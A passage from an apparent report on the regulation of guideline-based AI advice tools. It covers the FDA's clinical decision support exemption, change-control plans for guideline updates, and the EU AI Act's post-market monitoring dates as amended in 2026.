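Software that gives recommendations to patients or their carers doesn't qualify for this exemption, so a hospital's assistant for doctors and its chatbot for patients may fall under different rules.

The fourth condition is the most relevant to outdated guidelines. The FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the sources behind a recommendation, for example "clinical practice guidelines with the date or version". Its examples of exempt software include a tool whose drug recommendations match the current version of the FDA-approved label. The CPGBench results are another reason to have software print the guideline's name and date from the store. A printed date helps doctors who know that a newer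 edition exists, but others could still trust the old advice.

This guidance is not legally binding, although the statute behind it is. The FDA issued it on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from 6 January, so a system that stored the first version would have held a superseded document after 23 days.

A change to software that counts as a device may require a new application to the FDA. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes how a developer can submit a plan that covers the changes it expects to make, how it will develop, test and introduce them, and what effects they could have. After the FDA reviews the plan along with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each.

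A developer could use such a plan for guideline revisions. It might describe replacing the old edition in the document store with the new one, testing the update with an approved change record and a set of probe questions, and restoring the previous version if the system fails. The FDA would have to accept the plan, and Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that some modifications still need a new application. A revision that extended the software to a new disease might need one.

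### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to carry out post-market monitoring, which the law firm Cobalt describes as a continuing duty to watch a system's performance and risks once it is on the market. High-risk systems include the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. Whether a tax or tenancy chatbot counts as high-risk depends on what it does and who uses it.

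The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable in July 2026. According to its recitals, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late, which made compliance harder than expected. The main duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

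Providers will have some freedom in how they monitor. According to a European Parliament summary, the European Commission's proposal dropped a single prescribed monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, according to the client alert *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Until then, a provider could reasonably include probe results, samples of relevant conversations and a log of repairs in its own plan.

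The start date for monitoring is less clear than the dates for the main duties. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI* states that monitoring and serious-incident reporting have applied since 2 August 2026 to systems under Section A of Annex I. That is two years before the date Cuatrecasas gives for Annex I systems. Both could be right if monitoring has its own start date. A provider whose product may fall under Section A should have a lawyer check the amended Act, and until then it is safer to plan for the earlier date.
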